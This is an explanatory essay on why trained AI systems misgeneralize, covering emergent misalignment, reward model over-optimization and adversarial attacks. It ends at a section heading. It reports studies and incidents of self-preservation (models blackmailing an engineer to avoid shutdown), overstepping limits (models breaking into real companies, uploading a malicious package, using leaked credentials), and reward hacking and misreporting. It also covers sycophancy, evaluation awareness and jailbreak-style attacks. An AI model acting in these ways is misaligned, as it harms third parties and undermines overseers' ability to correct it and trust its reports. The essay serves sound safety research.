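Another of their experiments looks more like the human taste for sugar and fat. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so finding keys was the hard part. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. It kept hoarding something that had been scarce in training, even though nobody was trying to exploit that tendency.

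The agent went for the coin much more often when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere in it.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Language models can also learn something much broader than their training examples require. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on 6,000 examples in which the assistant answered coding requests with insecure code and did not mention the flaws. They then asked it a selected set of open-ended questions on other subjects. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, including claims that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave no misaligned answers. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples explained that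 they needed the insecure code for a computer security class.

Researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), it appears across model families, sizes and fine-tuning methods, but researchers still disagree about why such narrow data has such broad effects. One proposal is that the data strengthens a harmful persona the model had already learned to imitate. Consistent with this idea, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that some questions produced more misaligned answers than others, and they could use the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to partly predict which ones.

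Emergent misalignment may be less stable than the early results suggested. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that narrow fine-tuning did produce misalignment, but that the result was very sensitive to minor features of the data. At first, a few good examples seemed to restore good behaviour in a misaligned model almost at once. Much of this apparent recovery depended on the length of the responses, and once the researchers had evened out the lengths, they could push the models back and forth between good and bad behaviour.

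In these experiments, researchers chose the fine-tuning data, but nobody had to search for a trick question to trigger the bad behaviour. The questions were new only in that the fine-tuning had not covered them. Something like the model's goals or character changed, and this did not require a false belief. But the experiments are a poor match for contraception, because selection favoured sexual desire for serving fitness, and that link broke only later. The insecure code was bad behaviour from the start, and the model then behaved badly in other areas too.

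The experiments do support Soares's more basic claim that training examples do not fully determine what a model learns. "Write insecure code" and "be harmful" both fit Betley's dataset. The same uncertainty can help a developer, since a dataset of honest medical advice fits both "be honest about medicine" and "be honest".

### Good behaviour that carried over

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tested that possibility in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*. They wrote realistic conversations that called for traits such as truthfulness, caution and openness to correction. They used these for 5% of a model's reinforcement learning and compared it with a model that had the same amount of ordinary training. The model trained on the conversations did better on 44 of 53 separately built tests of things like deception, harmful advice and health.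 Across all 53, it scored an average of 9.1 percentage points higher. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

Two other versions of the experiment make it less likely that the model improved simply because its training had covered the test material. When the special conversations were only about health, the model still improved on 17 tests unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of cheating on coding tasks. When the conversations left out health and science, it still improved on health tests.

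Jagadeesh and colleagues also tried to undo the good training by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice. A comparison model became much worse on unrelated tests, as expected from work on emergent misalignment, but the model with the special training worsened far less. However, this comparison model had had no reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning might have given some of the same protection.

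Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found a failure in Claude 4 that resembles contraception more closely than the coin does. In fictional dilemmas, models working as agents inside a company sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to a gap in the safety training, nearly all of which consisted of conversations in which the model could only talk. When the model was given tools and a job, it fell back on what it had learned from internet text, probably including science fiction, about how AIs behave. It had new options, and the fault lay more in its goals than in its beliefs. The researchers had designed the dilemmas to tempt the model, so the test involved some searching for triggers, but they had not created the gap in its training.

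The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 near-copies of the test in which the assistant behaved well. This reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the example responses also reasoned about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%. They also tried a very different dataset, in which a *user* faced a dilemma and the assistant gave advice without using tools. Three million tokens (pieces of words) of this advice matched the result of 85 million tokens of near-copies, and the advice-trained model did better on a broader set of alignment tests.

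Kutasov and colleagues had similar success with documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, and with stories about admirable AIs. Together, the documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In related experiments, the gains from such documents survived later reinforcement learning. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning ended up with different values when they had earlier been trained on different documents about how they were supposed to behave.

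Not every attempt has worked. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs choosing to behave well, and a second model on documents about AIs behaving badly. The two models differed as expected on multiple-choice questions close to the documents. The difference mostly vanished in conversations, and on tasks where the models acted as agents, neither differed significantly from a model trained on no such documents. These results don't directly conflict with Anthropic's, because OpenAI's models, unlike Anthropic's, had no other safety training and were trained on a different kind of document.

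The successes count against reading premise 5 as a general law. A developer who finds that good behaviour has not carried over to a new kind of task can change the training and try again, and the change may also help in situations the developer never considered. Little in human ancestry corresponded to the 2% of levels with a moved coin. Someone who agrees with Soares could reply that his fictional company, OpenMind, also had good results until its AI became much more capable. The experiments do not address this objection, because each tests models at roughly the level of ability they had during training.

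### Four break-ins that nobody planned

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organizations' computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covered three incidents, and a September assessment added a fourth. In each test, the model had to find a secret piece of text by hacking into a fictional target. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. The instructions also did not specify which systems it was allowed to attack.

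The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5. To reach its target, the model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One leaked its credentials, which the model used to get into a security company's database. The model repeatedly described the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning.

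Anthropic at first took such statements more or less at face value, but was more sceptical in its September assessment. Investigators showed the results of the model's actions, one at a time, to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly concluded this in about 1% of cases. The investigators also replayed the moment when it was about to commit to the upload, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which it acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. It reliably gave up that route only when a message stated outright that the host was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of replays.

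The other three models went wrong in different ways:

- An internal research model ran tests to find out whether the internet was real, and wrongly decided that it was a replica. It stopped after recognizing a real company's name, but when investigators replayed that moment, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If they inserted a statement into its reasoning that the company was real, it always did.
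- Claude Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company, which had almost the same name as the fictional one, and assumed that the exercise included it. In replays, it acted against the site about 69% of the time. A notice on the site forbidding access cut this to 23%, and a firm note from the operator cut it to zero.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried eight times to abandon the task. The command for giving up did not work, and it went on to attack a third party.

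An outside company had built the exercises, and an error had connected them to the real internet. Nobody was looking for inputs that would make the models attack real businesses, so by the counterfactual test these are novelty failures, even though the task was to hack something. The connection gave the models new options, and the mixture of real and artificial evidence they saw was also new.

It is less clear whether beliefs or goals were at fault. Opus 4.7's behaviour depended mostly on a mistaken belief about permission. The research model was wrong about what was real, but its goal of finishing the task seems to have biased how it weighed the evidence. A false belief does not fully explain Mythos 5's behaviour, because making the belief harder to hold did not change what the model did. Anthropic is also unsure whether the belief was genuine.

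Mythos 5's habit of assuming it is in a simulation may itself be a proxy that worked in training. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, which may have biased its models towards assuming they are in one when unsure. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that a website was fake, which was true. However, Anthropic found no single root cause, and this behaviour became rarer during training. Anthropic suspects that learned reward hacking (earning a high score by cheating) contributed to Mythos 5's related tendency to break out of restricted environments.

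These failures only loosely resemble contraception. A couple using a condom know what it does, and they give up nothing they were consciously trying to achieve. The Claude models kept pursuing the task they had been given, but the restraint that should have limited how they pursued it failed. Mythos 5's case is somewhat like the human one, because a strong motivation overrode a weaker one when new options appeared.

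Evidence also suggests that training could have helped. Anthropic trained an early version of Mythos 5 partly on tasks that were impossible to complete legitimately, and rewarded the model for accepting failure. It released a version trained without these tasks, partly because staff found it more usable. In a later experiment, training on a wider range of such tasks lowered the average score for biased reasoning from about 4.1 to 2.8, on a scale where 1 is best. Anthropic now considers it a mistake to have left the tasks out.

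### What varied tests can show

The obvious response to failures in new situations is to test in more situations. Varied tests work by separating goals that usually go together. If the coin in a game is always on the right, no number of levels can show whether an agent's goal is to get the coin or to go right. A few levels with the coin elsewhere can show which it is.

Tests without a failure also put an upper limit on how often a system is likely to fail. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ tests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives roughly $p = 3/n$, so after 300 tests without a failure one can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%. This limit holds only for situations drawn from the same range as the tests. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) separates two assumptions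 that developers make when they go beyond that range. The first is that good behaviour will carry over when a model gets new tools, and the second is that it will carry over to real situations. The first assumption failed for Claude 4. Before the 2026 incidents, Anthropic had never run a hacking exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had correctly said that the environment, or at least the people in it, were fake. This makes the result hard to interpret, because a model may be safe in the real world if it does harm only when it correctly recognizes a simulation, but it is unsafe if it is too quick to assume it is in one.

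Current models are fairly good at recognizing tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell test transcripts from real ones. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three closed-source developers scored higher than that developer's older ones. Developers have since released stronger models.

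This measures what models can do when someone asks them. It does not show that they notice tests unprompted, or that noticing changes their behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that a model's answer to a later question does not reveal what it had recognized while doing the task. The evidence on behaviour is mixed:

- *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to make it less likely to mention being tested. In some cases, the model then became more likely to misbehave.
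- *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five complied with requests at noticeably different rates (a gap of more than 1%) depending on whether they seemed to be under observation.

According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested that the results seemed unreliable.

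Researchers can make tests more realistic by starting from real use. OpenAI tests for deception by taking real ChatGPT conversations, removing identifying details, and having the model write a new final reply. This works for situations that already occur in ordinary use, which don't include a real chance to take control from humans. To stage such a chance convincingly, researchers would have to offer something like working access to the computers that train the model, with no sign that anyone was watching. A model capable of exploiting real access may also be capable of spotting an imitation, but if the access is real, a failed test could cause the disaster it was meant to prevent.

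The 2026 break-ins are informative because the access was real and nobody had staged it. But the models had a chance to break into companies during an assigned exercise, and Anthropic found no sign that they had goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they did. So their behaviour is weak evidence about what a more capable model would do if it knew it could escape human control.

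## Training against a reward model until its score misleads

Nobody was searching for the failures in CoinRun or in Anthropic's hacking tests. Training against a reward model is itself a search for high-scoring outputs, and it can find ones that the reward model overrates, even though the developers want better answers and nobody intends to cheat.

### How outputs reach the errors

Reinforcement learning from human feedback repeats a short cycle. A company that refines a snack against its customers' taste goes through much the same steps:

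1. The policy writes several responses to a prompt. The company cooks several versions of the snack.
2. The reward model scores the responses. Tasters rank the versions.
3. An update makes the high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The company drops the versions that did badly and tries variations on those that did well.
4. After many rounds, the responses no longer resemble the ones in the reward model's training data, and some of them score better than they deserve. The snack is now sweeter and saltier than any food that human taste evolved to judge, and people like it more than its nutritional value warrants.

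The fourth step happens because some of a reward model's mistakes matter more than others. Training produces more of the kinds of responses the reward model overrates and fewer of the kinds it underrates, so overrating mistakes accumulate.

A reward model's score can exaggerate an improvement without doing harm. Suppose the true quality of responses and the reward model's error are independent and follow bell curves of the same width. Then, on average, half of any gain in score is real, so quality still rises with the score. But quality can start to fall if the errors get worse as responses become less like the reward model's training data.

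Length is a common example. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes how a reward model may be trained only on cases where the longer answer is better, and so learn that longer is always better. The researchers had seen optimized policies write very long answers when short ones would have been better. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing an apology.

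In *Better Call Reward* (2026), researchers trained a legal reasoning model on a proxy reward that they had deliberately built to favor surface features of its answers. The proxy reward rose from -0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. Answers grew by 87 words on average, and many reached the length limit. Because the flaw was deliberate, the experiment does not show how often real reward models are this poor.

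Ordinary accuracy tests can miss the problem. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a reward model may predict people's choices well on comparisons it wasn't trained on and still fail systematically on some group of prompts. Those comparisons usually come from the starting policy, and training then changes the responses the policy produces.

### The formulas of 2022

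To measure over-optimization, researchers need to know the true quality of many responses, and human judgements are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton therefore used a large reward model, which they called the gold model, in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used these labels to train smaller proxy reward models. They then optimized against a proxy and recorded the scores the gold model gave the results.

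They compared two ways of optimizing. Reinforcement learning changes the policy step by step, while best-of-$n$ sampling leaves it unchanged and selects the response with the highest proxy score from $n$ responses the policy writes.

They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the final policy $\pi$ and the starting policy $\pi_0$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

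This is zero when the two policies give every response $y$ the same probability, and it grows as the new policy favours responses that the old one rarely gave. With $d$ as the square root of this divergence, the true reward, measured from the starting policy, closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

The constant $a$ sets how fast quality improves at first, and $b$ sets how strongly over-optimization reduces that gain. Both constants differ between the two methods. Gao and colleagues attribute $b$ mostly to responses moving outside the range of the reward model's training data.

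Take $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$ for best-of-$n$, as an illustration. The true reward $d - 0.2d^2$ is highest where its slope, $1 - 0.4d$, is zero, which is at $d = 2.5$. For best-of-$n$, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so one can work out how many samples each distance requires:

| Samples ($n$) | Distance ($d$) | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
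| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 5.00 | 0 |

The first 16 samples bring almost four-fifths of the possible gain in true reward. Between 100 and 60,000 samples, the true reward hardly changes, although the proxy score keeps rising. By $d = 5$, which takes about 200 billion samples, the whole gain is lost, but nobody is likely to draw that many responses to one prompt.

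Reinforcement learning has no such practical limit, since each update starts from the policy produced by the last one. Its formula peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance, while the best-of-$n$ formula returns to zero at twice its peak distance. Reinforcement learning also requires far more KL divergence for the same improvement, so a given value of $d$ does not represent the same amount of optimization in both methods.

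The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula after looking at values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced over-optimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. The researchers were surprised that a policy with 6 billion parameters did not over-optimize more than one with 1.2 billion, though they tried only these two sizes.

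These models were tiny by today's standards, and no humans judged the final responses. The reinforcement learning formula still seems to apply beyond the original experiment. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that it also fits methods that train a policy directly on people's comparisons, with no separate reward model. That study used GPT-4's judgments as a stand-in for true quality.

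### Small average errors and rare large ones

Making the reward model's average error very small is not enough to prevent all this in best-of-$n$. As an invented example, suppose that scores run from 0 to 1 and that a reward model scores every response correctly except one in 1,000, which is useless but gets the top score. Its mean squared error is only 0.001. If the policy writes a single response, the user gets a useless one 0.1% of the time. If the policy writes 100 and the reward model picks the best, the user gets a useless one about 10% of the time. This rises to 63% with 1,000 samples and over 99% with 5,000.

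Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the reward model's mean squared error on responses from the starting policy. In some cases, best-of-$n$ falls short of a good alternative policy by an amount that grows roughly as $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$. Drawing more samples helps at first because a good response is more likely to be among them, but eventually the growing risk of picking an overrated one outweighs that benefit.

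They also designed a method that avoids the decline by capping how much more likely any response can become than it was under the starting policy. The cap stays the same however many samples the developer draws. If it is a factor of 10, the method returns the useless response in the example at most about 1% of the time. In tests on school mathematics problems, best-of-$n$ became less accurate as $n$ grew, while the new method did not. But a cap also holds back good responses that the starting policy rarely gives, and the researchers proved that in the worst case the reward model's errors reduce every method's performance.

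Developers more often use a KL penalty, which subtracts from the reward an amount proportional to the policy's divergence from where it started. The penalty is meant to keep the policy near responses that the reward model can judge. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that this can fail if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are rare but much more common than under a bell curve.

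Suppose the starting policy's chance of producing a response that scores above $t$ is $1/t^3$, and that these extreme scores are all mistakes. Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a billion responses. If the policy changes so that 1% of its responses score above 1,000, the average score rises by at least 10, with a KL divergence of only about 0.15. If instead one response in 10,000 scores above 100,000, the average still rises by at least 10, but the divergence is only about 0.0024. Making the high scores rarer and more extreme can bring the divergence as close to zero as desired while keeping the same gain in average score. Nearly all the responses are the same as before, so true quality hardly changes, and the KL penalty is too small to prevent the shift.

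If the errors are light-tailed, a small divergence allows only a small gain in score. If they are also independent of true quality, relaxing the penalty leads to better and better responses. The two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined seemed to be light-tailed. They also used an attack algorithm to look for inputs with extreme scores, but found none that raised the score much relative to the divergence required. The theorem shows only that a bad policy with a tiny penalty can exist. Training might never find it, and developers can rule out the problem by capping the reward. A cap can do harm where huge successes matter, as in trading stocks.

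Light-tailed errors do not explain why true quality fell in the 2022 experiments. Kwa and colleagues suggest that error and quality were not independent there, so the responses with the most inflated scores also tended to be worse. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training on human feedback has worked as well as it has.

In both theoretical results, optimization causes the distribution shift. The reward model may be accurate on typical responses, but the search makes unusual ones more common. Best-of-$n$ only selects among responses sampled from the starting policy, yet in the example with 5,000 samples, it turns an output that appeared once in 1,000 times into one that appears almost every time. With heavy tails, the overall shift can be so small that the KL divergence is close to zero, but it is concentrated on the responses with the worst errors.

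Exploitation and novelty therefore occur together here. By the counterfactual test this is an exploitation failure, because without the search the overrated responses would stay as rare as they were. But the search causes the failure by presenting the reward model with responses that its training data hardly covered. Byrnes's self-generated distribution shift also comes from inside the system, but the new ideas in his case spread because they work, whereas outputs trained against a reward model can spread because the model overrates them.

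This also limits what random testing can show. Even if 300 clean checks suggest that fewer than 1% of responses are badly overrated, that gives little protection when training searches through many thousands of responses.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

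OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early account of the causes. The company had made several changes to training that each looked beneficial alone, including an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer.

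OpenAI released the new version because its standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but the release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI later called the release the wrong decision. It added tests for sycophancy and said it would block future releases over problems of behaviour, even when the measurements looked good.

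This differs somewhat from the over-optimization that Gao and colleagues measured. OpenAI changed what it rewarded, and its account does not suggest that it just trained too long against the same reward. The ratings also came from real people, so a reward model that predicted them perfectly would have had the same fault. Gao and colleagues noted that their experiment left out this kind of error, in which people's ratings differ from what they actually want.

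The users' approval was genuine, but it was a poor guide to whether the answers were good for them. Similarly, the snack company would learn little about whether its product was healthy by asking customers if they enjoyed it. The trial with users had the same weakness as the new reward, because both relied largely on what people liked.

### Agents and automated graders

Much recent training uses automated graders in place of a model of human preferences. A coding agent, for example, gets a reward if its program passes a set of tests. The tests are a proxy for a working program, and an agent can sometimes pass them by reward hacking instead of writing one. Measured rates of reward hacking differ enormously between benchmarks:

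- *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) recorded rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.
- *SpecBench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 hacked 84% of the time on Kernel-Bench, a set of tasks about writing fast code for graphics chips. The other two models tested there also had rates of 70% or more.
- In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, judges classified 57.1% of final solutions as reward hacking. Rates ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6.

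The same model can score 0% on one benchmark and 84% on another, so these figures reflect particular tasks and definitions more than any model's general honesty. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) measured cheating more carefully in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*. They put a folder containing the official solution and the tests in each of 89 programming environments, and used software to record whenever an agent opened those files. This method doesn't rely on a judge's opinion, but it misses any other way of cheating.

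With no instruction about cheating, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the files in 34.5% of tasks, GLM-5.2 in 44.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 47.7%. A general warning not to exploit weaknesses reduced the rate to 15.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 25.0% for GLM-5.2, but Gemini's rose to 59.8%. When the instructions forbade reading the folder, GPT-5.6 Sol never read it, but Gemini still did in 16.3% of tasks. In *BAITBENCH*, a warning reduced the rate by only about 6 percentage points.

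Not every recorded hack was an attempt to deceive. In one task without a warning, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the work without it. In another task, GLM-5.2 got around an explicit ban in a more dubious way, reasoning that the instructions forbade it to read the files but not to run them.

The models weren't being updated during these tests, so the agents did any new searching while they worked. *SpecBench* still found that the gap between measured and real performance widened as agents got more steps, much as it does when training continues against a reward model.

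The habit may also come from earlier training. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) removed the answers from a set of programming environments and blocked internet access. Nearly every model tested still went looking for the answers, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui argues that the models had learned this shortcut in training environments that leaked solutions. If so, an exploitation failure in training left a habit that persisted when there was nothing to exploit. This does not settle whether such a model wants a high score or merely repeats what used to produce one.

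Developers can make automated graders harder to exploit by removing leaked answers and repairing faulty tests. The maintainers of Terminal Bench, the benchmark that Roth and colleagues adapted, revised 28 of its 89 tasks after the community reviewed them. Gui's experiment suggests that agents may still try to exploit a grader after such repairs prevent them from succeeding.

### Where a developer differs from a food company

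A food company has little reason to stop refining a recipe while sales keep rising, even if the snack harms its customers. An AI developer usually wants responses to be good as well as high-scoring, and has several remedies that a food company either lacks or has no reason to use.

The simplest remedy is to stop early. In the worked example, stopping anywhere between 100 and 60,000 samples gives at least 93% of the best result, so the timing need not be exact. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping earlier. But a developer has to notice that quality has stopped improving, which requires a measure other than the proxy score, such as careful human judgements that aren't used in training. OpenAI's evaluations and user trials in April 2025 were supposed to provide this check, but they missed the problem.

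A developer can also collect more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much this helps. In their model, the best possible improvement in true reward is at most about

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread in quality among responses, $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds $\log(pM)$, more optimization can't raise this limit and risks over-optimization.

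Because of the logarithm, additional data helps less and less. If $p$ is 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the amount of optimization the data can support, but raises the best possible improvement by only about 41%. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the predicted curve fitted the results very well. A plain logarithm fitted almost equally well in some cases, but improvement clearly did not grow in proportion to the data. As in 2022, a large reward model replaced the humans in these experiments.

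The most important difference is that a developer can retrain the reward model. Human taste would need many generations of selection to adjust to candy, whereas a reward model can learn from new comparisons as soon as people have made them. If people compare responses from the latest policy, the new data will include the responses that the reward model overrates, and it can learn to score them correctly.

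Gao and colleagues extended their formula to this case. If a developer covers the same total distance $d$ in $k$ rounds, retraining the reward model each time, the true reward should be $b\,d\log k$ higher than with a single round. Each extra round would help less than the one before, with the second adding about $0.69\,b\,d$, the third $0.41\,b\,d$ and the fourth $0.29\,b\,d$.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF on small models. In the first round, heavy optimization eventually made the policy worse than it was at the start. Retraining the reward model prevented this collapse, and worked best when the reward model learned from the comparisons of every round together. Most methods improved little after the third round, and none eliminated over-optimization. Badly over-optimized policies were hard to rescue, so restarting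 from the original policy in each round was more reliable than continuing from the last one. A developer who retrains the reward model may therefore have to discard some of the policy's training too.

Collecting new comparisons each time is expensive. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a cheaper approach, which retrains the reward model on its existing comparisons but gives more weight to those that resemble the policy's current responses. This improved results on summarization and chatbot tasks, but it cannot supply information about responses unlike any in the old data. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* describes another approach, in which the reward model also receives information about the policy's internal state, so its scoring can adapt as the policy changes.

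These remedies work best when the reward model is at fault. When the reward is the approval of real users, as with the thumbs-up ratings for GPT-4o, retraining a model to predict that approval more accurately does not help, because approval is itself a poor guide to the quality of a response. The developer can give the ratings less weight, but may be reluctant if the users who enjoy flattery are also the ones who keep coming back.

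## Attacks on AI systems in use

Once a developer releases a model, outsiders can search for inputs that make it misbehave. They exploit tendencies the model learned in training, much as candy sellers exploit the taste for sugar that people evolved. Some attackers are users who want help that the model should refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. Others hide instructions in a web page or an email and hope that someone else's AI assistant will obey them. Attackers can keep trying until something works, so a model that behaves well on average may still be easy to attack.

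### Random errors and searched-for errors

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, explain why this happens in programs that classify images. An image is a list of $n$ numbers, so one can treat it as a point in $n$-dimensional space. A boundary in that space separates the images the program gets right from those it gets wrong.

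Suppose the boundary is flat, and someone adds random noise to an image by changing each number by an amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation $s$. If the program gets a share $\mu$ of the noisy images wrong, the distance from the original image to the nearest error is

$$d = -s\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share $\mu$ of the curve to its left. For an error rate of 1% this is about $-2.33$, so the nearest error is $2.33s$ away. The number of dimensions does not matter here, because only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can cause an error.

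The total length of the noise grows with the number of dimensions, $n$, and is typically about $s\sqrt{n}$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, so the noise has a length of about $388s$. Someone who searches for the right direction therefore needs a change only about 1/167 as long as the noise. Even a random change ten times as long as the searcher's would cross the boundary less than once in $10^{300}$ tries.

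Making the program more accurate on noisy images helps surprisingly little:

| Error rate in noise | Distance to the nearest error | Typical noise length divided by that distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $2.33s$ | 167 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $3.72s$ | 104 |
| 1 in a million | $4.75s$ | 82 |
| 1 in a billion | $6.00s$ | 65 |

From the top row to the bottom row, random errors become ten million times rarer, but the searcher has to go only about 2.6 times as far.

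Ford and colleagues found errors at roughly the predicted distances in several image classifiers, even though real programs do not have flat boundaries. In one example, noise with a typical length of 31.4 made a program mistake a panda for a miniature poodle 0.1% of the time. A search found a change of length 0.189 that caused the same mistake, compared with the 0.246 the formula predicted. The match does not always hold, since one program for reading handwritten digits had learned to resist small deliberate changes but did worse than an ordinary program on most kinds of random noise.

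In these experiments, the search and the noise mostly seemed to reach the same region of errors. Novelty and exploitation can therefore expose the same flaw, though a searcher reaches it far more often. Nobody has a comparable formula for conversations with a language model, but these also have an enormous number of possible inputs, and ordinary testing covers very few of them.

### Weak players that beat superhuman programs

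Programs that play the board game Go train by playing against themselves, and the best are far stronger than any human. One might expect this training to make them resistant to attack, because their opponents were always trying to beat them.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although its training used less than 14% as much computing power as KataGo's. It lost to human amateurs but beat KataGo by luring it into blunders. Human experts who learned the strategy could beat several superhuman programs.

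This was the second weakness the researchers found. Their first attacker beat KataGo 99.9% of the time when KataGo did not look ahead. They patched KataGo against that attack and searched for a new attacker, which won all 1,048 games against the patched program without look-ahead. Look-ahead helped KataGo, but the new attacker still won 72% of games against the original version when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

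KataGo's developer began training the program on examples of the attack in December 2022. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others. In one, an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the other, the researchers built a Go program around a different type of neural network, in case the old type was causing the weakness. They then trained new attackers against each defence.

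| Go program | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on examples of the attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, with over twice as much of that training | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same program, against a new kind of attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on the newer attacks too | 65,536 | 56% |
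| Program after nine rounds, against the last round's attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same program, against a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| The same program and attacker, with more look-ahead | 4,096 | 4% |
| Program with a different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences partly worked. Extra training stopped KataGo from losing to the original attacker, and after nine rounds of training, the program rarely lost to one new attacker if it looked far enough ahead. But every defended program still lost a large share of games to at least one attacker, which had often received much less training than the program. Most of the new attacks were variations on the old one that a human player could handle easily. The programs had learned to counter particular examples of the attack but not the general strategy behind them.

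### How much effort attacks take now

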